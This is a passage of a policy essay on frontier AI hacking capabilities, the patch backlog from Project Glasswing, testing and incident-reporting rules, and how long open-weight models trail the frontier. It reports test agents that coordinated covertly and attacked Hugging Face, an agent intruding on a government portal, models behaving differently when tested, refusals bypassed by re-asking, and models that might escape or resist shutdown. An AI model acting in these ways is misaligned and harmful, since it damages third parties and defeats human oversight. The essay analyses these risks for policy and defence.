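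Everyone else had to rely on general advice. AISI told organisations to install security updates regularly, control access, configure their systems securely and keep comprehensive logs. It also directed them to Cyber Essentials, a scheme from the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's authority on computer security. Such advice can be given to everyone without showing attackers where to look, but a hospital can't use it to find out which of its programs contains a newly discovered flaw.

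The US government discussed Mythos Preview's abilities with Anthropic. Anthropic reports that the government later issued an export control directive to suspend all access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. By October the company was offering an updated version, Mythos 5.1, to vetted customers.

### Fixing what the model found

Finding flaws soon became easier than fixing them. Anthropic's May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the company's partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla owns its code and employs people to repair it, so it could act on the warning quickly.

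Open-source software often depends on volunteers. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes.

The table covers open-source flaws of every severity. The May figures come from The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch*, and the November ones from Anthropic's vulnerability disclosure dashboard (2026).

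| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |

Maintainers patched about 23 flaws a week between the two dates, while the number of reported flaws without a known patch tripled to about 4,500. At that rate, clearing the backlog would take nearly four years. The true backlog may be smaller, because Anthropic doesn't learn of every patch and some reports are mistaken. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without independent checks. The November totals also include findings from other Claude models.

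Critics find even less progress. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, counted only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, compared with 629 on the dashboard. It also found that Anthropic had recorded nearly 12,000 more findings since September but just 15 more fixes.

Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, analysed 34 of Anthropic's reports. He concluded that 19 did not describe security flaws and confirmed six as low severity, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Each mistaken report takes time that a maintainer could have spent on a real flaw.

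Anthropic's October figures are much larger. Partners reported at least 129,000 verified flaws from April to July, and the company had found about 5,500 more in open-source software. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports that the partners' figure came from only 33 organisations and that there were over 9,300 patches, or one for every 14 or 15 flaws, though a single patch may fix several. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, but this is an extrapolation by a company that sells the models.

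Some people doubt that the danger justified the alarm. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, they point out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests and launched without causing a catastrophe. VulnCheck credits Anthropic's work with finding 442 publicly catalogued flaws, and found evidence of attackers exploiting only two of them.

This counts against the most dramatic predictions, but it can't show whether the warning was useful. Attackers may have ignored the flaws because the flaws were unimportant or because defenders had already fixed them. GPT-5.5 was also a closed model, so OpenAI could restrict what customers did with it.

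OpenAI was close behind Anthropic even in April. On the day of Anthropic's announcement, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was finalising a similar model for a small set of companies. Supervision has to cover all the companies near the frontier, because a regulator that supervised only the leading one would have had little time before a second company had the capability.

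### Failures in 2026

The attack on Hugging Face, which lasted from 11 to 13 July, began during a test of hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company did not discover until four days later, on 20 July, that its own agents had probably carried it out.

METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. An ordinary test of hacking skill measures whether agents can break into a system, so it might not reveal that hundreds of them could organise themselves. The incident also shows that restricting a model's release does not protect outsiders from accidents during testing.

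Late reporting caused another failure. On 18 June an AI agent entered an Australian government portal, but nobody told the government until 10 September, twelve weeks later. Some of that time may have passed before the developer noticed the intrusion, in which case better monitoring would have helped more than a stricter reporting deadline.

Measurement also reached its limits. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In May it estimated that Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours and warned that its current tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons. A result of "at least 16 hours" is still a warning, but it doesn't show whether the horizon is 20 hours or 200.

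Anthropic had the same problem with its own tests. Mythos Preview got top or near-top scores on many of the most objective tests, so the company relied more on trends and staff reports. It admits that trends are noisy and backward-looking, and that staff impressions may be unreliable. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic found it hard to tell whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical training, so it applied strong safeguards.

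Past trends gave too little warning of the jump in AI models' hacking ability. The Decoder reports that AISI had already shortened its estimate of how long this ability takes to double, but Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded even the faster trend. It was unclear whether the two models marked a new trend or a one-time jump.

Some tests, such as expert red-teaming and trials with human participants, also take too long to keep up with development, so Anthropic ran them on an earlier version of Mythos Preview. It then compared the two versions' automated test scores to check that the final version had similar dangerous abilities. This is a reasonable compromise, but it could miss an ability that appeared late in training and that the automated tests did not measure.

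Late in the evaluation, Anthropic discovered other oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating what the model could do and of relying too much on monitoring the model's written reasoning. Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently.

Good testers can underestimate a model for ordinary reasons too. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on tests of more than 30 systems, and in it the institute acknowledges that it may generally underestimate their maximum capabilities. One reason is that outside developers build better scaffolds. In late 2024, the best scaffolds raised the average success rate on a set of programming problems by almost 40 per cent compared with a basic scaffold.

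### Duties to test and report

Most of these failures have a legal remedy. The table compares two sets of rules for frontier developers, the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and California's SB 53. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act's duties, which are binding.

| Remedy | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
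| Evaluation before internal use | Lighter tests at set points in development; a full report when the model goes on the market | Large developers send summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months |
| Outside evaluators | Required, with exceptions | Large developers disclose how far they used them, but need not use any |
| Government access | The Commission can demand access to evaluate a model itself | No general power to test models |
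| Incident reporting | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Whistleblower protection | No retaliation; staff must hear about the official reporting channel | No retaliation against staff responsible for safety; large developers need an anonymous channel |

Evaluating models before internal use matters because many hazards arise before release. Anthropic did this voluntarily with its 24-hour review. California's quarterly summaries could arrive too late to help with a model like Mythos Preview, which was announced publicly only six weeks after its first wide internal use. A short notification before internal use would give a government more warning than a longer report months later.

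Giving outside evaluators and governments access to a model makes it less likely that its developer will miss a danger or play it down. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to several outside groups, including government organisations, and used their results in its risk assessment. Outsiders need enough time, computing power and information to do more than repeat the company's own tests.

The European code also calls for open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, the closest either set of rules comes to requiring a search for unforeseen dangers. Such a duty is hard to enforce because a regulator can check that testers spent time looking, but not that they looked in the right place.

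**Incident reporting** would have helped most with the Australian portal, but neither set of rules clearly covers such a case. The European code gives a company five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, counted from when it learns that its model was involved. The report goes to European authorities, and the code doesn't require them to tell Australia.

California's definition of a critical safety incident is narrower. It mostly covers death, injury or catastrophic harm, and models that deceive their developer to escape its controls in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. For compliance purposes, Anthropic describes catastrophic risk as including more than 50 deaths from a single incident or $1 billion in damage. An agent could enter a government portal without any of this happening. A duty to notify the victim promptly would cover this gap with little burden.

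**Whistleblower protection** helps when someone inside a company knows of a danger and managers keep it quiet. It would have made no difference between 13 and 20 July if nobody at OpenAI yet knew that the company's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

There is little public evidence that shows how well these rules work. The Commission has been able to impose fines only since August 2026. California keeps incident reports confidential, and its first anonymised annual summary is not due until 2027. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether few reports mean few incidents or poor compliance. Developers have so far provided more information through voluntary publications, but they can stop publishing when the news is bad.

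### Whether the warning fits later models

A warning from a frontier model is most useful if cheaper models later develop the same danger. AISI's comparison of open and closed models suggests that they do for short hacking tasks, on which GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6. Anyone who had studied Opus 4.6 in February would have had a good idea of what GLM-5.2 could do on such tasks in June.

The prediction was less accurate for long attacks. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled. AISI could not tell whether it stalled because of poor hacking or poor planning. The cause matters for forecasting because a better scaffold might fix a planning problem without making the model better at hacking.

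A later model can be more dangerous than an earlier, more capable one if its safeguards are weaker, as they generally are in open-weight models. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past these refusals just by asking again a few times.

Lower prices also change the danger because attackers can afford more attempts. By AISI's figures, an attacker could make about 71 attempts on the simulated network with V4-Pro for the cost of one with Opus 4.6. If V4-Pro succeeded one seventy-first as often, each success would cost about the same. This advantage disappears if V4-Pro can't complete the attack at all. A useful warning would therefore include the model's capability, its success rate without safeguards, and the cost of an attempt.

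A frontier model may not be the first to develop every dangerous skill. Mythos Preview was Anthropic's most capable model, but it did worse than the older Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 on one test of evading the checks that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. A cheaper model from another company can likewise be better than a frontier model at a particular skill. Testing only the most capable models overall would then miss the first warning, so evaluators also need to test the best open-weight models for known dangers.

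## What can be done once cheaper models have the capability

A government can test open-weight models to learn that a known danger has spread, but it cannot take the models back. Once people can get a capability from a downloaded model or a small training run, oversight of frontier developers no longer governs that capability, though it may still govern the next one. For example, anyone can now download GLM-5.3, so no rule that binds Anthropic or OpenAI affects who uses it to build software exploits. The same rules still matter for attacks on hardened networks such as AISI's Zero Energy, which OpenAI's newest models can break into and open-weight models probably cannot yet.

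Some control remains after an open model is released. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a set of guidelines that the AI safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai, points out that running and modifying the largest open models takes substantial computing power and skill. Most people would have to rent a copy from a hosting company, which can check its customers and watch for abuse. This control weakens as small models catch up, because people can run them without a hosting company. Models that fit on one gaming graphics card have trailed the frontier by 6 to 12 months.

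The measured lags suggest that society has roughly 4 to 12 months to prepare, minus any delay in noticing or disclosing the capability. Society can use that time to prepare for the spread, defend itself with stronger models, or try to lengthen it.

### Adapting before a capability spreads

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls this window an *adaptation buffer*, a limited time when people know what malicious actors will soon be able to do and can still prepare.

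Toner distinguishes between two kinds of policy goal. A *frontier target* concerns the best models at any given time. For instance, a government that wants to know how fast AI is advancing can watch the few developers with the largest computing clusters. A *fixed-capability target* concerns one particular ability, such as helping a novice hack the US power grid or make smallpox in a garage. That ability gets cheaper over time, so the number of people a government would have to watch keeps growing. Preventing misuse is a fixed-capability target, so she thinks governments should expect the ability to spread and prepare for it.

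She sees two ways to lengthen the buffer: developers can delay open releases, which moves its end later, or researchers can predict a dangerous capability sooner, which moves its start earlier. She welcomes trials that measure how much a model helps people make biological weapons, because such trials can show that a capability is close before any model fully has it. If evaluators saw a capability coming three months before it appeared, and open models followed five months after it appeared, defenders would have eight months. Unlike delaying a release, better forecasting also doesn't keep a model from people who would use it well.

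*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a framework for deciding how to use the time. It describes a chain of events: someone develops a capability, it becomes available, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and the harm has wider effects. Frontier rules act on development and availability. Adaptation reduces harm at the later stages, taking as given which capabilities exist and who has them. *Avoidance* makes dangerous use harder or riskier for the user, *defence* makes it less likely to succeed, and *remedy* limits the damage when it does.

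The table applies this to one of their cases, a terrorist group that uses AI to attack critical infrastructure such as a power grid or a hospital.

| Stage | What happens | Measures that reduce the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Use | The group uses AI to plan and carry out the attack | *Avoidance:* international agreements on tracing and prosecuting attackers; better detection of intruders |
| Initial harm | Systems go offline or suffer lasting damage | *Defence:* AI tools that find and patch flaws; networks for sharing information about attacks |
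| Wider impact | Deaths, economic losses, possible conflict between states | *Remedy:* backup power for hospitals; drills for restarting the grid; compensation |

Most of these measures work whichever model the attackers use. A hospital with backup power can keep treating patients during a power cut, whether the cause is an attack using a frontier model, an attack using a downloaded one, or a storm. Adaptation also leaves people free to use models for good purposes, whereas removing a model's knowledge of virology would hinder students and medical researchers as well as terrorists.

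Bernardi and colleagues offer the measures as illustrations and do not claim they are the best ones. They want society to repeat a cycle of identifying a risk, choosing responses, carrying them out and checking whether they worked. They call the capacity to do this *resilience*. As an early example, they cite the US defence research agency DARPA and its health counterpart, ARPA-H, which invested in protecting infrastructure because the agencies expected AI tools for finding software flaws to spread. Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to frontier regulation, and two of them, Lennart Heim and Markus Anderljung, also helped to develop the case for that regulation.

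Adaptation's main weakness is that it tends to be slow. Bernardi and colleagues note that society took decades to act against smoking after people widely understood its harms. The people who must act may not know about the risk, their organisations may lack money or expertise, and countries may fail to coordinate. Nobody can solve all of these problems in a few months, so most of the necessary organisations have to exist before those months begin.

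### Defending with stronger models

Leading developers will usually have a better model than the one that has spread, and defenders can use the better model. According to Pilz and colleagues, whether this defence works depends on the balance between offence and defence, the size of the leader's advantage, and what the law permits.

Some capabilities are *offence-dominant*, meaning they help attackers more than defenders even when the defenders have the better model. Pilz and colleagues cite a review of military technology which found that the balance varied widely and that missiles probably favour the attacker. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, reports early polling in which experts leaned towards thinking that hacking also favours the attacker, at least in the short term. A single successful exploit is enough for an attacker, so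 defenders have to guard against all of them. Zhang adds that AI tools are not yet reliable enough for defenders to trust them fully in the systems that attackers are most likely to target.

A defender with a better model than the attacker's may still leave some flaws unfixed. Suppose a system has 20 flaws that the attacker's model could find, and the defender's model has a 95 per cent chance of finding and fixing each one, independently of the others. The chance that it fixes all 20 is only 36 per cent (0.95^20). At 99 per cent per flaw, the chance is 82 per cent. These figures are invented, and they overstate the attacker's advantage because a remaining flaw may be hard to turn into an attack. But they suggest that a slightly better model may not be enough to protect the system.

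The defender's advantage is largest against individuals and smaller against an authoritarian state or an irresponsible company that can train a model close to the frontier. Pilz and colleagues add that the advantage could shrink if leading developers put safety before new capabilities.

Legal permission matters because defence can be intrusive. A program that protects a bank's network may need access to sensitive systems and the authority to act without waiting for a human. Protecting people from AI-written manipulation may require monitoring their private messages. Pilz and colleagues want governments to set standards that preserve privacy but let the defences work. Governments may also have to pay for the defences, since developers may otherwise have little reason to build them.

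Toner accepts that defending with better models is one way to use the buffer, but wouldn't rely on it alone. A commenter on Toner's essay adds that "automation isn't automatic", so using frontier models against weaker ones takes preparation. Project Glasswing supports this, since Anthropic's partners found flaws much faster than maintainers could fix them.

### Delaying the spread

If neither preparation nor a better model can stop an attack, governments can still try to keep the capability from spreading. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a technology should spread widely if it helps defenders more than attackers, and that governments should limit it if it favours attackers and could cause catastrophic harm. They consider limits debatable if it favours attackers but the harm would stay local.

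By this test, they would restrict models that can help people engineer pathogens or attack critical infrastructure. They suggest tracking chips, protecting weights, and having countries agree not to release the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist.

They aim to protect weights from terrorists and disloyal employees, and think complete security against the most capable states is implausible. That level of security could take years to achieve and would drive away many of the foreign researchers American companies depend on. They also think publishing the weights of such a model may be far more dangerous than losing them to a rival superpower, because terrorists are much more likely than governments to create biological weapons.

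To apply the test, someone must know which side a capability will favour. Pilz and colleagues think this is hard to predict, so they suggest preparing precautionary measures, possibly including a halt to research in particular areas.

Toner agrees with Hendrycks and colleagues about the danger but thinks trying to prevent the spread indefinitely would be ineffective and oppressive. She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear weapon kept falling. At first, inspectors could watch large stocks of uranium and advanced enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. AI is developing this way, although nuclear technology did not. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today can often run on a gaming chip a couple of years later.

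One reply is that society may have no good way to adapt to some attacks. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that many viruses still have no cure, and that a pathogen multiplies while researchers look for one. Even a restriction that some people evade could then save lives, because fewer people would have the capability in any given year.

Toner assumes that the cost of a capability will fall, but Barnett would restrict the research that lowers it. He considers algorithmic progress and the release of a dangerous model almost impossible to reverse, so governments would have to act early. He thinks regaining track of chips that have already spread would be difficult but not impossible. But his plan also strengthens Toner's complaint about intrusiveness. If developers learned to train dangerous models across many small clusters, governments might have to limit the memory of unmonitored clusters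 or ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic.

Toner often finds that people who advocate nonproliferation really want to delay open releases by a year or two, and she supports some delay herself. She also sees a use for export controls aimed at the frontier. They can't stop someone from putting eight chips in a basement, but they can reduce the number of groups able to build a cluster of hundreds of thousands of chips. Her objection is convincing against permanent restrictions on ordinary computing, but it doesn't rule out temporary delays, as long as somebody uses the extra time to prepare.

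### When to publish a model's weights

For an open-weight model, much of the delay depends on its developer. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) found no commonly adopted standard for deciding whether to release a model's weights, so one company could freely publish a model that another considered too dangerous. They propose several levels of openness, with developers releasing more only when they have credible evidence that they can manage the risks. Licence terms offer little protection. For example, Meta's licence prohibited military use, but people allegedly used its models for Chinese military purposes.

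Tse and colleagues judge a release by what the model can do, who might misuse it, where people will run it, and how well society can withstand the harm. Because nobody can recall a published model, they would set a lower threshold for dangerous capabilities than they would for a closed model. They would also test what a well-resourced team could make the model do with further training, since a few training steps can often remove its safeguards.

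The results place a model in a green, yellow or red zone. Developers may publish the weights of a green model. They should restrict or stage the release of a yellow one and suspend the release of a red one.

Including society's resilience makes sense, because a capability does less damage where people have prepared for it. But anyone in the world can download published weights, so the developer would have to consider the least prepared countries, and a single company is badly placed to assess them.

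Tse and colleagues present Z.ai's own GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release. Vetted security partners tested the model first, other users then got access through Z.ai's service, and Z.ai released the weights last. This gave Z.ai time for safety tests, but the two weeks it added to strengthen its safeguards would have given hospitals and utilities very little extra time to prepare. Z.ai also stands to benefit from a standard that its own release meets.

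A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data. Tse and colleagues consider this one of the most durable safeguards, because later training does not easily restore what the model never learned. Removing the knowledge after training works less well, and researchers have undone the removal by training a model on as few as ten unrelated examples. Even with filtering, a user can supply the missing information or connect the model to a search tool.

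Filtering training data probably works better for biology than for hacking. A developer can leave out papers on dangerous pathogens without making the model worse at unrelated tasks. But Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability came from general skills, such as coding, that customers want.

### Cyberattack

Adaptation has a clear advantage against cyberattacks because defenders can patch software flaws. But someone has to write the patch, and everyone who uses the software has to install it.

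Maintainers who patched serious open-source flaws took two weeks on average, but most of the flaws Anthropic had reported still had no known patch in November.

Installing a patch can take much longer. Hendrycks and colleagues contrast Chrome, which updates frequently, with critical infrastructure, where software can stay unpatched for years or decades. The equipment may have to run without interruption, the software's maker may have gone out of business, or other systems may work only with the old version.

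Suppose power plants can install updates only during one maintenance stop a year, and the stops are spread evenly over the year. A third of the plants would have a stop within a four-month window, and 58 per cent would have one within a seven-month window. Every plant would have one within twelve months, but could install the patch then only if it was ready before the stop.

The damage from a cyberattack could last much longer than the attack. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how hackers might switch digital thermostats on and off every few minutes until the power surges burned out transformers. Replacing transformers can take years, so utilities would need to order spares before an attack.

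Four months may therefore be enough for a browser maker with its own engineers, while even twelve are too few for a water company that relies on abandoned software. The water company needs protection that doesn't depend on patches, such as backup systems and a practised plan for restoring service. Toner also suggests a large programme to teach infrastructure operators about the attacks they are likely to face. She wants widely used security software to include new AI capabilities before attackers can get those capabilities.

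Some of this has to be ready before the window opens. Operators need to know what software they run, and maintainers need enough money and staff to handle many more reports. Smaller defenders need access to the best models, which Project Glasswing gave to only about 200 organisations. There is little evidence so far that attackers have exploited the flaws Anthropic's models found, so slow patching has not yet proved disastrous.

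### Biological weapons

It may already be too late to withhold some biological advice. Before publishing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested it on practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. Zhang reports that it scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model, and that other leading open-weight models did about as well. The best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. These scores suggest that withholding advice is no longer a reliable defence, although they don't show that a novice could succeed in a laboratory.

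An attacker also needs materials, which a model can't supply. Someone trying to make a pathogen may order synthetic DNA, and the supplier can screen the order for dangerous sequences and refuse it. Pilz and colleagues think that such screening, together with controls on laboratory equipment, could stop malicious actors even when the knowledge is widely available.

These controls are harder to enforce than those on nuclear materials. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection of essays by American and Chinese authors, Michael O'Hanlon notes that biological laboratories are not the large, distinctive sites that make arms control easier. Efforts to find a way to verify the Biological Weapons Convention have also failed so far. He still thinks screening people who want to use advanced DNA synthesis tools is promising.

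Another contributor to the collection, Qi Haotian, warns that AI design tools become most dangerous when laboratory oversight is weak and people can get materials across borders. An attacker could look for the least careful supplier in the world, so one country's screening rules only partly protect it.

American policy on screening has also been unstable. Toner points to the screening rules in President Biden's executive order on AI as an example to follow, but President Trump has since revoked that order. A law would be harder to reverse. It would also need to cover benchtop synthesisers, which let laboratories make DNA themselves, and orders that people split into fragments to avoid detection.

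A window of 4 to 12 months could be enough to improve a screening system that already works, for example by adding newly dangerous sequences to its list. It would rarely be enough to pass a law, persuade other countries to do the same and equip every supplier.

Medical defences take even longer to develop. Covid-19 vaccines were developed exceptionally fast, but the first widely authorised ones still arrived about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, and most people waited longer for a dose. Toner therefore favours preparations that would help against many pathogens, including broad-spectrum antivirals, facilities that can quickly increase vaccine production, stocks of protective equipment and better systems for detecting outbreaks. Governments would have to start on most of these well before a model showed the dangerous capability.

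Delaying a release helps more in biology than in computing because preparation takes longer. A ban on publishing models with an expert virologist's skills could allow more time to prepare, although OpenAI's results suggest that open models may already be close to that level on some tasks. The ban would also have to cover specialised design tools.

### Models that escape control

Patching and screening make it harder for people to misuse AI. A model that escapes control is a different problem, because there may be no user to identify or deter.

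Bernardi and colleagues consider a gradual loss of control, in which companies and governments hand more decisions to AI until people can no longer oversee them effectively. Regulators could limit automation in important roles until a system has proved trustworthy, require human approval for major decisions, and remove systems that cause harm. But these measures work only if people can still switch the system off.

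Barnett suggests this may not be true of models capable of *autonomous replication and adaptation*, which could obtain computing power, copy their weights to new servers and adapt to attempts to shut them down. Some of these models might spread widely without being able to cause large-scale harm. For the dangerous ones, Barnett cites a report by the research organisation RAND on extreme countermeasures, such as shutting down the global internet or disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses. Even these might fail, because some data centres are shielded against such pulses.

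Whether a stronger model would help depends on which model has escaped. If a weak model were copying itself onto poorly protected servers, defenders could use a stronger one to find the copies and fix the flaws that let them in, much as they would against a human hacker. If the best available model escaped, defenders would have no stronger model to use. And if advanced models are hard to control in general, as Pilz and colleagues warn they may be, defenders might not be able to trust their own models.

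There may also be no time to prepare before a model causes harm, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. Frontier oversight is therefore especially important for uncontrollable models, but its protection may not last. Pilz and colleagues note that even if every leading developer recognised that a certain kind of model was uncontrollable and refused to deploy it, falling costs would let more and more people build one.

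One of those people might then release it on purpose. Hendrycks and colleagues mention ChaosGPT, an AI agent that someone instructed to cause harm. It achieved nothing, but they worry that a more capable agent could steal money online, as North Korea has done, and use the money to expand its operations.

Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. They may be right about the evidence, but nobody can shut down every copy of a downloaded model, which is a clear reason for concern. Waiting for an escape to provide the evidence would be dangerous.

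Toner does not extend her argument to this danger, because people have no experience of adapting to machines more capable than themselves. Twelve months might be enough to prepare for a weak escaped model if cloud companies could already detect stolen accounts and governments had the authority to disconnect a data centre. If nobody could contain the model, no amount of time after training would be enough, and governments would have to prevent the training, as in Barnett's plan.
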